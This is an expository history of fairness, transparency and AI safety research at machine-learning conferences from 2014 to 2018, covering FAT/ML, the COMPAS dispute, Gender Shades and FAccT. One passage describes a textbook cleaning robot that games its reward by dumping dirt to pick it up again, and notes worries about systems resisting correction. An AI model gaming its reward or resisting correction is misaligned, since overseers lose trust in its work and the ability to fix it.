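# How AI safety, fairness and transparency entered the machine-learning conferences, 2014 to 2018

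## What were the machine-learning conferences like before 2014?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples how to classify, predict or act. Three areas of research deal with what can go wrong when people rely on such programs. Fairness researchers study whether automated decisions are unjust to groups or individuals, and how to measure and prevent such injustice. Transparency means being open about how people build and use a system, and being able to understand its decisions. AI safety is research on preventing unintended harmful behaviour by AI systems, including systems more capable than today's. Between 2014 and 2018 researchers brought all three subjects to the main machine-learning conferences, mostly through one-day workshops, because of the way computer scientists publish.

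### Why computer scientists publish at conferences

In most sciences, researchers go to conferences to hear about work in progress and publish the finished article in a journal, but most computer scientists treat the conference paper as the finished article. Vardi (2009), in *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research*, dated the dominance of conferences to the early 1980s and knew of no other scientific community that works this way. University promotion committees were slow to accept the practice, and Vardi credited a 1999 Computing Research Association memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, with persuading them. The memo argued that a conference paper reaches print in seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article, has four or five reviewers instead of two or three, and lets the researcher present the work to peers. Amato,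 Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, still describe conferences as the primary place to publish, often with acceptance rates below 20%.

The committee that selects papers for a leading conference strongly influences who gets a job. Lance Fortnow, a theorist of computation, complained in Communications of the ACM in 2009 that conferences had become mainly a way to rate papers and people. He argued that committees settle hard cases by consensus, which favours safe, incremental papers over ones that explore new directions. His evidence came from theoretical computer science, where nearly half of the papers that won the Gödel Prize had either been rejected at first or never appeared at a top theory conference. He offered no such evidence for machine learning, but its conferences selected papers in much the same way, so a doctoral student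 with a paper on an unfamiliar subject had reason to expect the same treatment.

### NIPS and ICML

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, held every December, was called NIPS for short until November 2018 and has been called NeurIPS since. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, the founding programme chair, recalls in Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)* that he opened the first meeting, in Denver in 1987, with one speaker on the engineering side of neural networks and one on the biological side. He was so strict about quality that he tried to reject a fellow organiser's paper. The other large general conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), meets in summer. It grew out of a workshop that Jaime Carbonell, Ryszard Michalski and Tom Mitchell organised at Carnegie Mellon University in July 1980, according to George Mason University's *Photos from ICML'06, AAAI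 Fellows Symposium and AAAI'06*.

In 2013, NIPS accepted about one paper in four. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2013 Venue Overview* lists 1,420 submissions and 360 acceptances. Of the accepted papers, 20 were presented as full talks, 52 as short "spotlight" talks, and the remaining 288 as posters. The main conference had a single track, so everyone could hear the same talks.

These papers make up the main track. Three other kinds of session surrounded it.

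| Session | Who decides on the content | Weight in a career | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | Reviewers and a programme committee judge full papers, which appear in the proceedings | Highest | The whole conference |
| Tutorial | The conference picks experts to teach an established subject | An honour for the speaker, but no new publication | Newcomers and people from neighbouring areas |
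| Symposium (NIPS) | Organisers invite speakers and panels | Little for those who attend | Larger than a workshop's |
| Workshop | Workshop chairs choose among proposals; volunteers then choose the talks, with lighter review and usually no formal proceedings | Low | Mostly people with an interest in the subject |

The *NIPS 2014 Workshop Book* (NeurIPS, 2014) lists one day of tutorials, followed by three days of the main conference and two days of workshops.

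### How a workshop comes about

Workshops began with a proposal from a few volunteers. The workshop chairs for December 2014, Francis Bach and Amir Globerson, set out the schedule in NeurIPS's *NIPS 2014 Post-Conference Workshops* (2014). Proposals were due on 2 August, and the chairs promised decisions on 14 August. They suggested that organisers publicise their workshop within a week of the decision, accept submissions until 9 October, and choose among them by 23 October. The workshops took place on 12 and 13 December, nineteen weeks after the proposal deadline.

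In ICML's *Call for Workshops* for 2014, the chair asked only for a title, a topic, a format, a motivation, short biographies of the organisers, some possible speakers and participants, and related publications, and promised a decision in two weeks. After that, the organisers controlled the format, style and content almost independently of the main conference. In NeurIPS's *NIPS 2012 Post-Conference Workshops* (2012), the chairs told organisers that a call for contributions was optional and had no bearing on whether a proposal succeeded, so a workshop could consist entirely of invited talks and debate.

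The chairs of the NIPS workshops wanted argument. In 2012 they stated a preference for controversial issues and open problems, in almost the same words that Lazzaro (1996) had circulated in *NIPS 96 Call for Papers/Workshops*. In NeurIPS's *NIPS 2013 Post-Conference Workshops* (2013), that year's chairs, Rich Caruana and Gunnar Rätsch, advised organisers to keep at least half the schedule for questions, discussion and breaks, because talks otherwise ran over and workshops turned into small conferences. One 2013 workshop, at Lake Tahoe, stopped from 10:30 to 15:30 for lunch and skiing.

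A workshop was an easy way to test interest in a new subject. The conference provided the rooms and registration, and the audience had already come for the main track. The volunteers who ran the workshop risked some weeks of work and very little reputation. If the room filled, they could use the attendance to argue for another workshop the next year. For example, the organisers of the 2013 workshop on optimisation, the sixth in its series, cited "packed (to overpacked)" attendance at the earlier ones in their proposal.

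NIPS did not pay travel costs for workshop speakers. It gave each workshop two free registrations in 2012 and 2013, and four per day in 2014. Organisers who wanted to bring in lawyers or social scientists, who had no other reason to attend, had to find the money elsewhere. The chairs also preferred proposals with more confirmed speakers, which favoured organisers who already had contacts.

Other AI conferences made similar offers, sometimes in terms that fit safety, fairness and transparency better. In 2013 the organisers of IJCAI, a general AI conference, asked for workshops that would bring together groups unaware of each other's research. ECML/PKDD, the European conference on machine learning and data mining, listed economic and social questions among the possible themes in its *Call for Workshop Proposals* for 2014.

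### One example of each subject

Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants will commit another crime. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out that data exists only on who is arrested, not on who commits crimes, and the police may arrest more people in neighbourhoods they patrol more. A program that fits these records well will reproduce the skew. A program can also be unfair when its records are accurate. If students in a large group hire tutors and retake an admission test while students in a small group do not, the same score means different things in the two groups. A program that minimises its total number of errors will fit the large group, because that group contributes more to the total, and will misjudge students in the small group more often.

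The technical part of transparency is called interpretability, which is work on models, or explanations of models, that people can understand. For example, a program that guesses personal traits from the pages a person "likes" on Facebook may use thousands of likes in a calculation that makes no sense to a reader. Foster Provost, a data scientist, described a second program that lists the likes that contributed most to a given guess, in order of importance. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and blogger, reported his example in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Transparency also includes questions that an explanation program cannot settle, such as whether a bank should publish its credit-scoring model, which O'Neil and her fellow panellists argued about on the same day.

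The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives a simple example of a safety problem. A designer rewards a cleaning robot for the amount of dirt it picks up, so the robot can score best by picking up dirt, dumping it back on the floor and picking it up again. The machinery works, and the robot does exactly what the designer rewarded. This mistake is a nuisance in a cleaning robot, but safety researchers worry about it in a system powerful enough to resist correction.

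### What the conferences had of each by 2013

The archived NeurIPS programme for 2013 lists 35 workshops, none of them on fairness, transparency or safety. There were workshops on health care, education and environmental sustainability, but their organisers wanted to apply machine learning to those fields, not to examine the harm it might do there. A workshop on transfer learning covered "dataset bias", using "bias" in its statistical sense, and the problem of carrying a model from one kind of data to another. Researchers in 2013 treated this as a problem of accuracy. Safety researchers later took it up as distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

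Paper titles give a similar picture, though the search method had a weakness. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 conference and journal papers for 28 words related to ethics. They found at most about 12 matches per thousand titles in any five-year period at the six AI and robotics conferences in the sample, and no clear trend at NIPS or ICML. But their list includes "privacy", "law" and "fooling" and leaves out "fair", "discrimination", "interpretable" and "safe", so the search would have missed most of the work relevant to this report.

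Of the three topics, transparency had the longest history at the conferences. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, published at NIPS, Towell and Shavlik (1991) extracted rules from neural networks that experts in molecular biology could follow. Four years later, also at NIPS, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that works without access to the inside of a network. TREPAN runs cases through the network, including invented ones, records the answers, and builds a decision tree (a flow chart of conditions) that gives the same answers as often as possible. On 303 heart-disease cases, the network was right 84.5% of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and a tree learned directly from the data 71.0%. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the cases. Craven and Shavlik measured how comprehensible the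 trees were by their size and did not ask anyone to read them.

By 1995 there was enough of this work to review, as Andrews, Diederich and Tickle did that year in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Other researchers avoided opaque models altogether. Ronald Rivest had shown in 1987 how a program can learn a decision list, a chain of "if this, then that, otherwise" rules that a person can read from top to bottom. So the main track was open to explanation, at least when it came with accuracy figures that a reviewer could check. Later interest is harder to trace. "Rule extraction" is among the suggested workshop topics in both 1996 and 2012, but much of the 2012 list looks like a copy of the older one, and the chairs dropped the item in 2013.

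AI safety was furthest from the conferences. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of researchers on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its members were generally sceptical that machines would escape human control, but supported more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. No series of workshops at NIPS or ICML followed. The people who took such outcomes seriously worked at small institutes, mainly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California (founded in 2000 under another name) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005). They wrote mostly for one another and for philosophers. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) note in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that safety and fairness research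 had no common origin, and the early institutions support this.

Research on fairness began next door, in data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published "Discrimination-aware data mining" in 2008. They looked for discrimination in records of past decisions by comparing rules. Let *B* be a circumstance such as living in a certain town, *A* membership of a protected group, and *C* the refusal of a loan. Their measure is the ratio

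conf(*A*, *B* → *C*) / conf(*B* → *C*),

where conf is the share of the people described on the left of the arrow who met the outcome on the right. If a bank refused a quarter of all applicants from the town but three quarters of the minority applicants from the same town, the ratio is 3. An analyst, or a law, sets the value above which a rule counts as discriminatory. The method also covers indirect discrimination, in which a postcode stands in for race.

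"Fairness Through Awareness", by Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, appeared at a theory conference in 2012. They first attacked the obvious definition of fairness, equal rates of favourable decisions in each group. An employer could satisfy it by interviewing the best candidates from one group and deliberately weak ones from the other. They proposed instead that a system treat similar individuals similarly. If *M*(*x*) stands for the probabilities of the possible decisions about person *x*, then for every two people

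*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and *d* how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. The difficulty lies in *d*. Chouldechova and Roth object that to agree on such a measure one may already have to solve the problem of fairness.

Also in 2012, the data-mining conference ICDM hosted a workshop on discrimination- and privacy-aware data mining, two years before NIPS had anything comparable. In 2013 Richard Zemel, one of Dwork's co-authors, published "Learning Fair Representations" with colleagues in the main track of ICML. Chouldechova and Roth describe a "trickle" of papers every year from at least 2008, which seems about right.

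O'Neil, by contrast, wrote on mathbabe that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, they were on nobody else's radar "as far as I know". She was right to add that qualification, because Pedreschi and his colleagues were three years ahead of her, and Hardt, whom she thanks for organising the fairness workshop at NIPS in December 2014, had put "Fairness Through Awareness" online with his co-authors in the spring of 2011. But little in her previous work in finance and online advertising would have led her to a data-mining conference in 2008 or a theory conference in 2012. "Marginal" is a fair description of fairness and safety at NIPS and ICML in 2013, but it is too strong for interpretability, which had been in the NIPS proceedings since 1991, and for fairness within data mining. There is better support for O'Neil's observation that by 2014, people from law, computer science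 and policy who worked on the same problem had begun meeting to discuss it.

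## How did a fairness workshop become a conference?

The people O'Neil had in mind met in Montreal on 12 December 2014, at a one-day NIPS workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. By February 2018, much the same group was running a sold-out two-day conference at New York University. Between the two events, journalists investigated a program that American courts use, which started an argument about the program. Researchers then showed algebraically how both sides' figures could be correct.

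### The first workshop

Moritz Hardt, then at IBM Research, and Solon Barocas, who studied the ethics and policy of data mining at Princeton, organised the Montreal meeting, one of 18 NIPS workshops that day. They justified it by citing a White House review of "big data", which President Obama had ordered at the start of 2014 and given 90 days. In May the reviewers warned that automated decisions about eligibility could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and asked for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". "Our workshop takes up this call", Hardt and Barocas wrote in NeurIPS's workshop book. On the NeurIPS web page *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they also cited the reviewers' alarm about how an "impenetrable set of algorithms" might affect people's autonomy.

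Hardt and Barocas asked machine-learning researchers how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can be accurate without discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful. They also asked whether a classifier can be both powerful and easy to interpret, whether it will stay accurate once people know which signals it relies on and can change their behaviour to suit, and whether there are practical ways to test if an existing classifier complies with a policy. A computer scientist could hope to answer any of these questions with a theorem or a program, and that was probably deliberate. Hardt and Barocas presented fairness as a constraint on practical applications and as a source of new computational problems.

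O'Neil missed the first two talks but described the rest on her blog, mathbabe. Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher, wanted social scientists to work alongside machine-learning specialists. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted that it would reach finance, where firms, unlike Bell Labs and Microsoft, had no tradition of hiring social scientists. Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* is a near-transcript of Wallach's talk.

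Michael Tschantz then reported experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising. They started a set of browsers with no history and treated each one as a simulated user. The "men" and "women" made the same searches and differed only in their stated sex. The men saw far more advertisements for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000. In the 2015 paper by Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Amit Datta, the male group was shown these advertisements 1,852 times and the female group 318 times. The experiment did not show who was responsible. Google's program might have produced the gap, or the advertiser might have decided that men would be more willing to pay for coaching. O'Neil added that the same test an hour later might give another result, because Google constantly changes its algorithm and advertisers change their budgets.

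Sorelle Friedler spoke about work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on programs that sort job applications. They defined precisely when a designer has removed enough of the data that can stand in for race, such as postcodes. The version they published in 2015 tests whether a program can still predict the protected attribute from the remaining data. To repair the data, they replaced each person's score with a rank within that person's group. A mathematics department that wanted 40% women among its graduate students would rank men and women separately and make offers from the top of both lists. O'Neil pointed out that this is essentially affirmative action and counted it as an argument for the policy.

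Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed using cryptography so that an agency could commit in advance to one algorithm and later prove that it had used that algorithm in a particular case. Lawyers call this procedural fairness, because everyone gets the same rules. O'Neil noted that this does not help if the rules are unjust.

The least technical session, which may also have been the most prescient, featured David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who worked in Washington with civil-rights groups and policymakers. In the discussion, participants agreed that legislators respond to stories, "especially to stories with innocent victims", and resolved to look for such stories.

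### From Montreal to Stockholm

Some accounts trace FAT/ML to ICML, which is wrong by one meeting. ICML hosted the second workshop, seven months after Montreal.

| Workshop | Date | Place | Held with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 December 2014 | Montreal | NIPS |
| Second | 11 July 2015 | Lille | ICML |
| Third | 18 November 2016 | New York | Data Transparency Lab conference |
| Fourth | August 2017 | Halifax, Nova Scotia | KDD, a data-mining conference |
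| Fifth | 14–15 July 2018 | Stockholm | ICML |

ICML lists seven organisers for the 2015 workshop: Barocas and Hardt, joined by Friedler, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Wallach. All five newcomers had presented work in Montreal or had a co-author who did. All but Scheidegger also ran the 2016 workshop.

The organisers held that third meeting away from the machine-learning conferences. They joined the Data Transparency Lab, whose conference was non-academic, and a new workshop for people who measure the behaviour of online systems from outside. The new workshop's organisers saw FAT/ML as complementary to theirs, according to CITP's *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*. In FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* (2016), Barocas and colleagues asked for four-page papers, to be reviewed anonymously. Authors could publish the same work elsewhere, and several of the organisers were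 also editing a special issue of the journal *Big Data* for longer papers. The programme committee included Salvatore Ruggieri, one of the three researchers who had started an older line of research, discrimination-aware data mining, in 2008.

Another workshop's list, SoGood's *Related events* (2017), counts the August 2017 meeting as the fourth workshop in the series. Its host, KDD, met in Halifax from 13 to 17 August, and ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017) advertised algorithmic transparency among that year's highlights. The fifth and last workshop lasted two days instead of one. IJCAI's *Workshops* (2018) places it in a three-day "federation" with three workshops on interpretable and explainable AI. In the call, FAT/ML (2018), the organisers asked especially for work on causes. They worried that machine learning's usual emphasis on prediction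 left people without useful recommendations. For example, a program that predicts who will fail a course does not help a teacher work out what to do about it.

Other fields copied the format. The *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web* (2017), held in Perth in April, dealt with bias in search advertising, pricing and image recognition. FATREC's *Call for Papers* (2017) aimed to do for recommender systems, which suggest films or products, what FAT/ML had done for machine learning. So by the summer of 2017 the subject had several annual meetings with different hosts, but no main track of its own.

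### The COMPAS dispute

On 23 May 2016, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner of the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of a program called COMPAS. The company Northpointe sold COMPAS to American courts, which used it to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The article opens with two defendants. An 18-year-old Black woman had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in the street, and COMPAS rated her high risk. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery had shoplifted tools, and COMPAS rated him low risk. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for another theft.

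The reporters also obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.9% of the Black defendants who were not charged again, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants. It had given a low score to 47.7% of the white defendants who were charged again, compared with 28.0% of the Black defendants.

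Northpointe's researchers answered in July 2016 that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, though neither side disputed the other's arithmetic. They considered what a score means to the judge who reads it, and compared how often defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend. The rate was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. By that standard the program treated the two groups about equally, and if anything was slightly harder on white defendants.

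Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, explained how this could happen in "Fair prediction with disparate impact". She presented a short version at FAT/ML in November 2016 and published the full paper in the special issue of *Big Data* the next year. For any group of people and any program that labels them high or low risk,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

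Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk. ProPublica had compared FPR and FNR, and Northpointe had compared PPV.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, 500 reoffend. With an FNR of 0.2, the program correctly labels 400 of them high risk. With a PPV of 0.8, those 400 are 80% of everyone labelled high risk, so the program has labelled 500 people in all, 100 of them wrongly. Those 100 come from the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 20% and the same PPV and FNR, the program correctly labels 160 of the 200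 reoffenders and wrongly labels 40 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 5%. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be labelled high risk in the first group, although the label is equally reliable in both groups and the program misses the same share of reoffenders.

The same calculation works for Broward County, where about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new charge within two years. With the PPV and FNR given above, the formula yields false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's figures apart from rounding. If COMPAS had been as accurate for Black defendants as for white ones, with a PPV of 59% and an FNR of 47.7%, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 38%. Roughly speaking, then, most of the gap came from the difference in base rates. This does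 not show that the program was fair, because the base rates measure new charges rather than crimes.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had put a similar result online in September 2016, for numerical scores instead of yes-or-no labels. They set three conditions. A score should be calibrated, so that in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should the people who do not. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that no score can satisfy all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly.

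These results ended the hope that a better program could satisfy everyone. Someone now had to decide which kind of equality mattered more, and the answer depends on a person's position. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, while a judge using the score cares about how reliable it is. A designer can equalise the false positive rates by accepting a label that means different things for different groups, but whether that is a good trade-off is not a mathematical question.

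Another, more basic question was whether courts needed COMPAS at all. In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that people recruited online, who read only a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. All three were right about two-thirds of the time.

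### A conference of its own

The founders announced the new conference in the summer and autumn of 2017. The founder of the research institute Data & Society, danah boyd, circulated the call among internet researchers. Papers were due on 6 October, and the conference would meet on 23 and 24 February 2018. It would be called "FAT*", pronounced "FAT star", and would cover more than machine learning. _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ (Benthall, 2018) explains the asterisk as a wildcard, the character that stands for anything in a computer search.

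Judging by its call for papers, FAT* provided what the workshops had lacked. Computer scientists needed full review and published proceedings, and FAT* offered both, explicitly welcoming longer versions of workshop papers. Many law and social science journals refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings, so FAT* also let authors choose a "non-archival" option, which gave papers the same review but published only their abstracts. The organisers divided submissions into six tracks, from theory and security to law, policy and social science, so that each paper would go to reviewers who knew its subject.

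In a press release of 30 January 2018, ACM FAccT, as the conference is now called, announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, chosen with a committee of 46. It expected over 450 people at New York University's law school, with foundations and technology companies helping to pay. In *CFP*, the call for the following year's conference, Ekstrand reported that the event had sold out, with 450 people attending, and that the organisers had accepted 25% of submissions, which implies about 70 papers submitted. The acceptance rate was close to that of NIPS in 2013, which mattered to a community that wanted its papers taken seriously.

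Of the seven people who had organised the FAT/ML workshop in Lille, all but Hardt had some part in the conference. Barocas was general chair, and Friedler chaired the programme committee with Christo Wilson. Datta and Tschantz also returned with a paper on discrimination in online advertising, this time with two legal scholars among their co-authors.

PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) includes two of the 17 papers as single-page abstracts. One is about the "right to explanation" in European law and the other is about the limits of automated moderation on social media. The organisers had created the non-archival option for this kind of work. The other papers vary widely. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson won a prize for a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be fair. Chouldechova and three colleagues in Auckland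 won another for a case study of a program that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate.

Danielle Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied how arrest records that reflect where the police patrol affect predictive policing. They modelled a predictive policing program as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the department draws a ball and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If officers find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the other, its colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, and nearly every patrol goes to that neighbourhood. More data makes the error worse, because the program learns only from places it has already sent officers. They proposed discounting the crimes that patrols discover in proportion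 to how often the program sends patrols to that neighbourhood.

The tutorials ran in parallel strands, two of them for "translating" between disciplines. According to the programme published by ACM FAccT, a public defender, a statistician and an entrepreneur taught computer scientists about pre-trial detention, and a former official of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission talked about hiring software. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, presented "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics" to social scientists. He matched competing definitions to the people who would want them, a pattern that had already emerged in the COMPAS dispute.

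### Gender Shades

The best-known paper of the first conference is "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, about 80% in one and 86% in another, so a program could score well on them and still fail on darker faces.

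Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each portrait as female or male and, with a dermatologist's help, graded the skin on a six-point medical scale. Grades one to three counted as lighter and four to six as darker. They ran every portrait through the three programs and counted the mistakes for each of the four combinations of gender and skin shade.

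| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Testing by skin colour alone or by gender alone would have understated the problem. Face++ was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, but it misjudged the gender of more than a third of darker-skinned women. Overall error rates understated the problem even more, since Microsoft's program was right on about 94% of the portraits. The study has limits. Its labels allow only two genders, its official portraits are easier to classify than snapshots, and it tested programs that guess gender rather than programs that identify suspects.

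"Gender Shades" contains no new learning algorithm, but it seems to have led the companies it named to improve their products. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit later in 2018, after the companies had seen the results and released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which "Gender Shades" had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group, which is fairly good evidence that the publicity caused the improvement.

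### From FAT* to FAccT

The conference was independent in its first year. In 2019 it met in Atlanta as an official conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. It met in Barcelona in January 2020 and took the name ACM FAccT immediately afterwards. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) counted 224 papers from the conferences of 2018 to 2021, 186 of them full length. Only 17 of the 224 came from the first year, so the conference had grown several times over by its fourth.

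FAccT has continued, meeting in Athens in 2025 and in Montreal, where FAT/ML began, in 2026, and it has issued a call for papers for 2027. It now has features typical of a large conference, such as area chairs who supervise the reviewers, a colloquium for doctoral students, a travel-support scheme and a written policy on sponsors.

### Had the field reduced justice to formulas?

The organisers of FAT/ML raised this objection to their own work. In their calls for 2016 and 2018, they asked, "Are there any dangers in turning questions of fairness into computational problems?" They also asked who decides what is fair once a program is set to maximise fairness.

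In *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, a paper that carries the heading of the KDD conference in Halifax, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) argued that researchers had been answering the easier questions. They found plenty of research on whether a system's results are fair and whether there is a fair technical way to build it, but almost none on whether anybody should build it. Their example was software that infers mental health from social media. Researchers had published such models after peer review, apparently without controversy. But news that Facebook had been classifying teenagers by feelings such as worthlessness caused an outcry that equal error rates for boys and girls would not have calmed.

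Their deeper complaint was that an engineer with a data set could choose a definition of fairness and build it into a system without giving the people affected any say. Skirpan and Gorelick proposed that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition for the setting in question and give those affected a way to object. This standard is demanding but vague. Like the formulas, it does not specify how much objection should stop a system, or what to do when affected groups disagree, as victims of crime and defendants might about COMPAS.

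Ben Green and Lily Hu, then at Harvard, made a related argument in "The Myth in the Methodology", presented in Stockholm in July 2018 at the ICML workshop "Machine Learning: The Great Debates". They objected to how researchers had read the impossibility results. Chouldechova and Kleinberg had proved that certain statistics cannot all be equal. The conclusion that fairness itself is impossible, or merely a matter of trade-offs, follows only if fairness consists of those statistics. Green and Hu thought it also depends on what the court does with a score and on why the base rates differ. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues had gone further at FAT* that February, arguing that courts should stop using machine learning to predict individual crimes and that researchers should use it to look for the causes of crime.

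Some of the founders came to agree with much of this. The programme of the 2019 conference, as ACM FAccT records it, opened with a session on "Framing and Abstraction". Andrew Selbst, boyd, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi presented "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", which lists traps that designers of fair algorithms can fall into. One is assuming that a tool built for one setting will be fair in another. Another is believing that a formula can capture a concept whose meaning people settle by argument and procedure. In the same session, Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell described how researchers on educational testing had devised many of the same formulas in the 1960s and 1970s, found that they conflicted, and largely given up without agreeing on any of them.

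For the 2020 conference the organisers set up CRAFT, a programme that ACM FAT* said was meant to "formally acknowledge and welcome" criticism from artists, activists and scholars of all disciplines. Its sessions included "Lost in translation" and "Burn, Dream and Reboot!" (ACM FAT*, *2020 program*, 2020). The fullest defence of technical work came at the same conference, in "Roles for Computing in Social Change" by Rediet Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and three colleagues. They accepted that much of this research treats an unjust situation as fixed. But they argued that computing could still help people who want deeper change, because it can measure a problem, force an institution to state its aims, show what technical fixes cannot achieve, and draw public attention to an old injustice through a new example.

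The history of the field gives some support to defenders of formal fairness research. ProPublica's case against COMPAS and Buolamwini and Gebru's case against the face-analysis companies both rely on comparing error rates between groups, and these error rates are formal measures of fairness. Without such measures, critics of formal fairness would have had less to discuss. Their criticism is strongest against a narrower practice, in which a researcher takes a public data set, adopts a definition of fairness from an earlier paper and publishes an algorithm that satisfies it slightly better.

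Laufer and colleagues read and classified the 224 papers from the first four conferences. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17% (a paper could have several topics). Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and few with fair procedures. On accountability, researchers mostly proposed audits and industry standards and wrote little about regulation. Of the 75 papers that used an existing data set, 14 used American census records on income and 13 used COMPAS. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original data.

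These figures support the complaint about narrow topics better than the complaint about formulas. By the same classification, 33% of the papers used qualitative methods such as interviews, and 30% belonged to the humanities, social sciences and arts. Work in law, social science and ethics also became more common between 2018 and 2021. So "reduced justice to formulas" describes the workshop years and the first conference better than FAccT in 2021, although most papers were still technical.

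Laufer and colleagues also sent a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 (6.5%) replied. With so few replies, the survey is useful for identifying the kinds of complaint people had, but not for estimating how many people shared them. Three quarters of those who replied had a technical background. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". On a five-point scale, respondents gave the conference 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of mixing disciplines on the quality of peer review. They rated the development of algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit and noticeably lower for its effect on society.

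Their written comments conflict. Some thought FAccT authors were too ready to improve technology that nobody should use, too attached to American values, or too close to the technology companies. Others had met open disdain for engineers, or complained that the field was now "all about [criticism]". One worried that a separate conference might isolate "people who are concerned with values-oriented work" from the technical community, the audience Hardt and Barocas had gone to Montreal to reach.

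## How did AI safety enter the machine-learning conferences?

Hardt and Barocas had taken fairness directly to NIPS. Three weeks later, researchers who worried about advanced AI held their own conference, and only afterwards looked for places to meet at NIPS and ICML. By then most people in machine learning had read about the subject in the press. Google had bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than people and the harm they might do. Elon Musk, who had read the book and invested in DeepMind, had said of AI that "we are summoning the demon".

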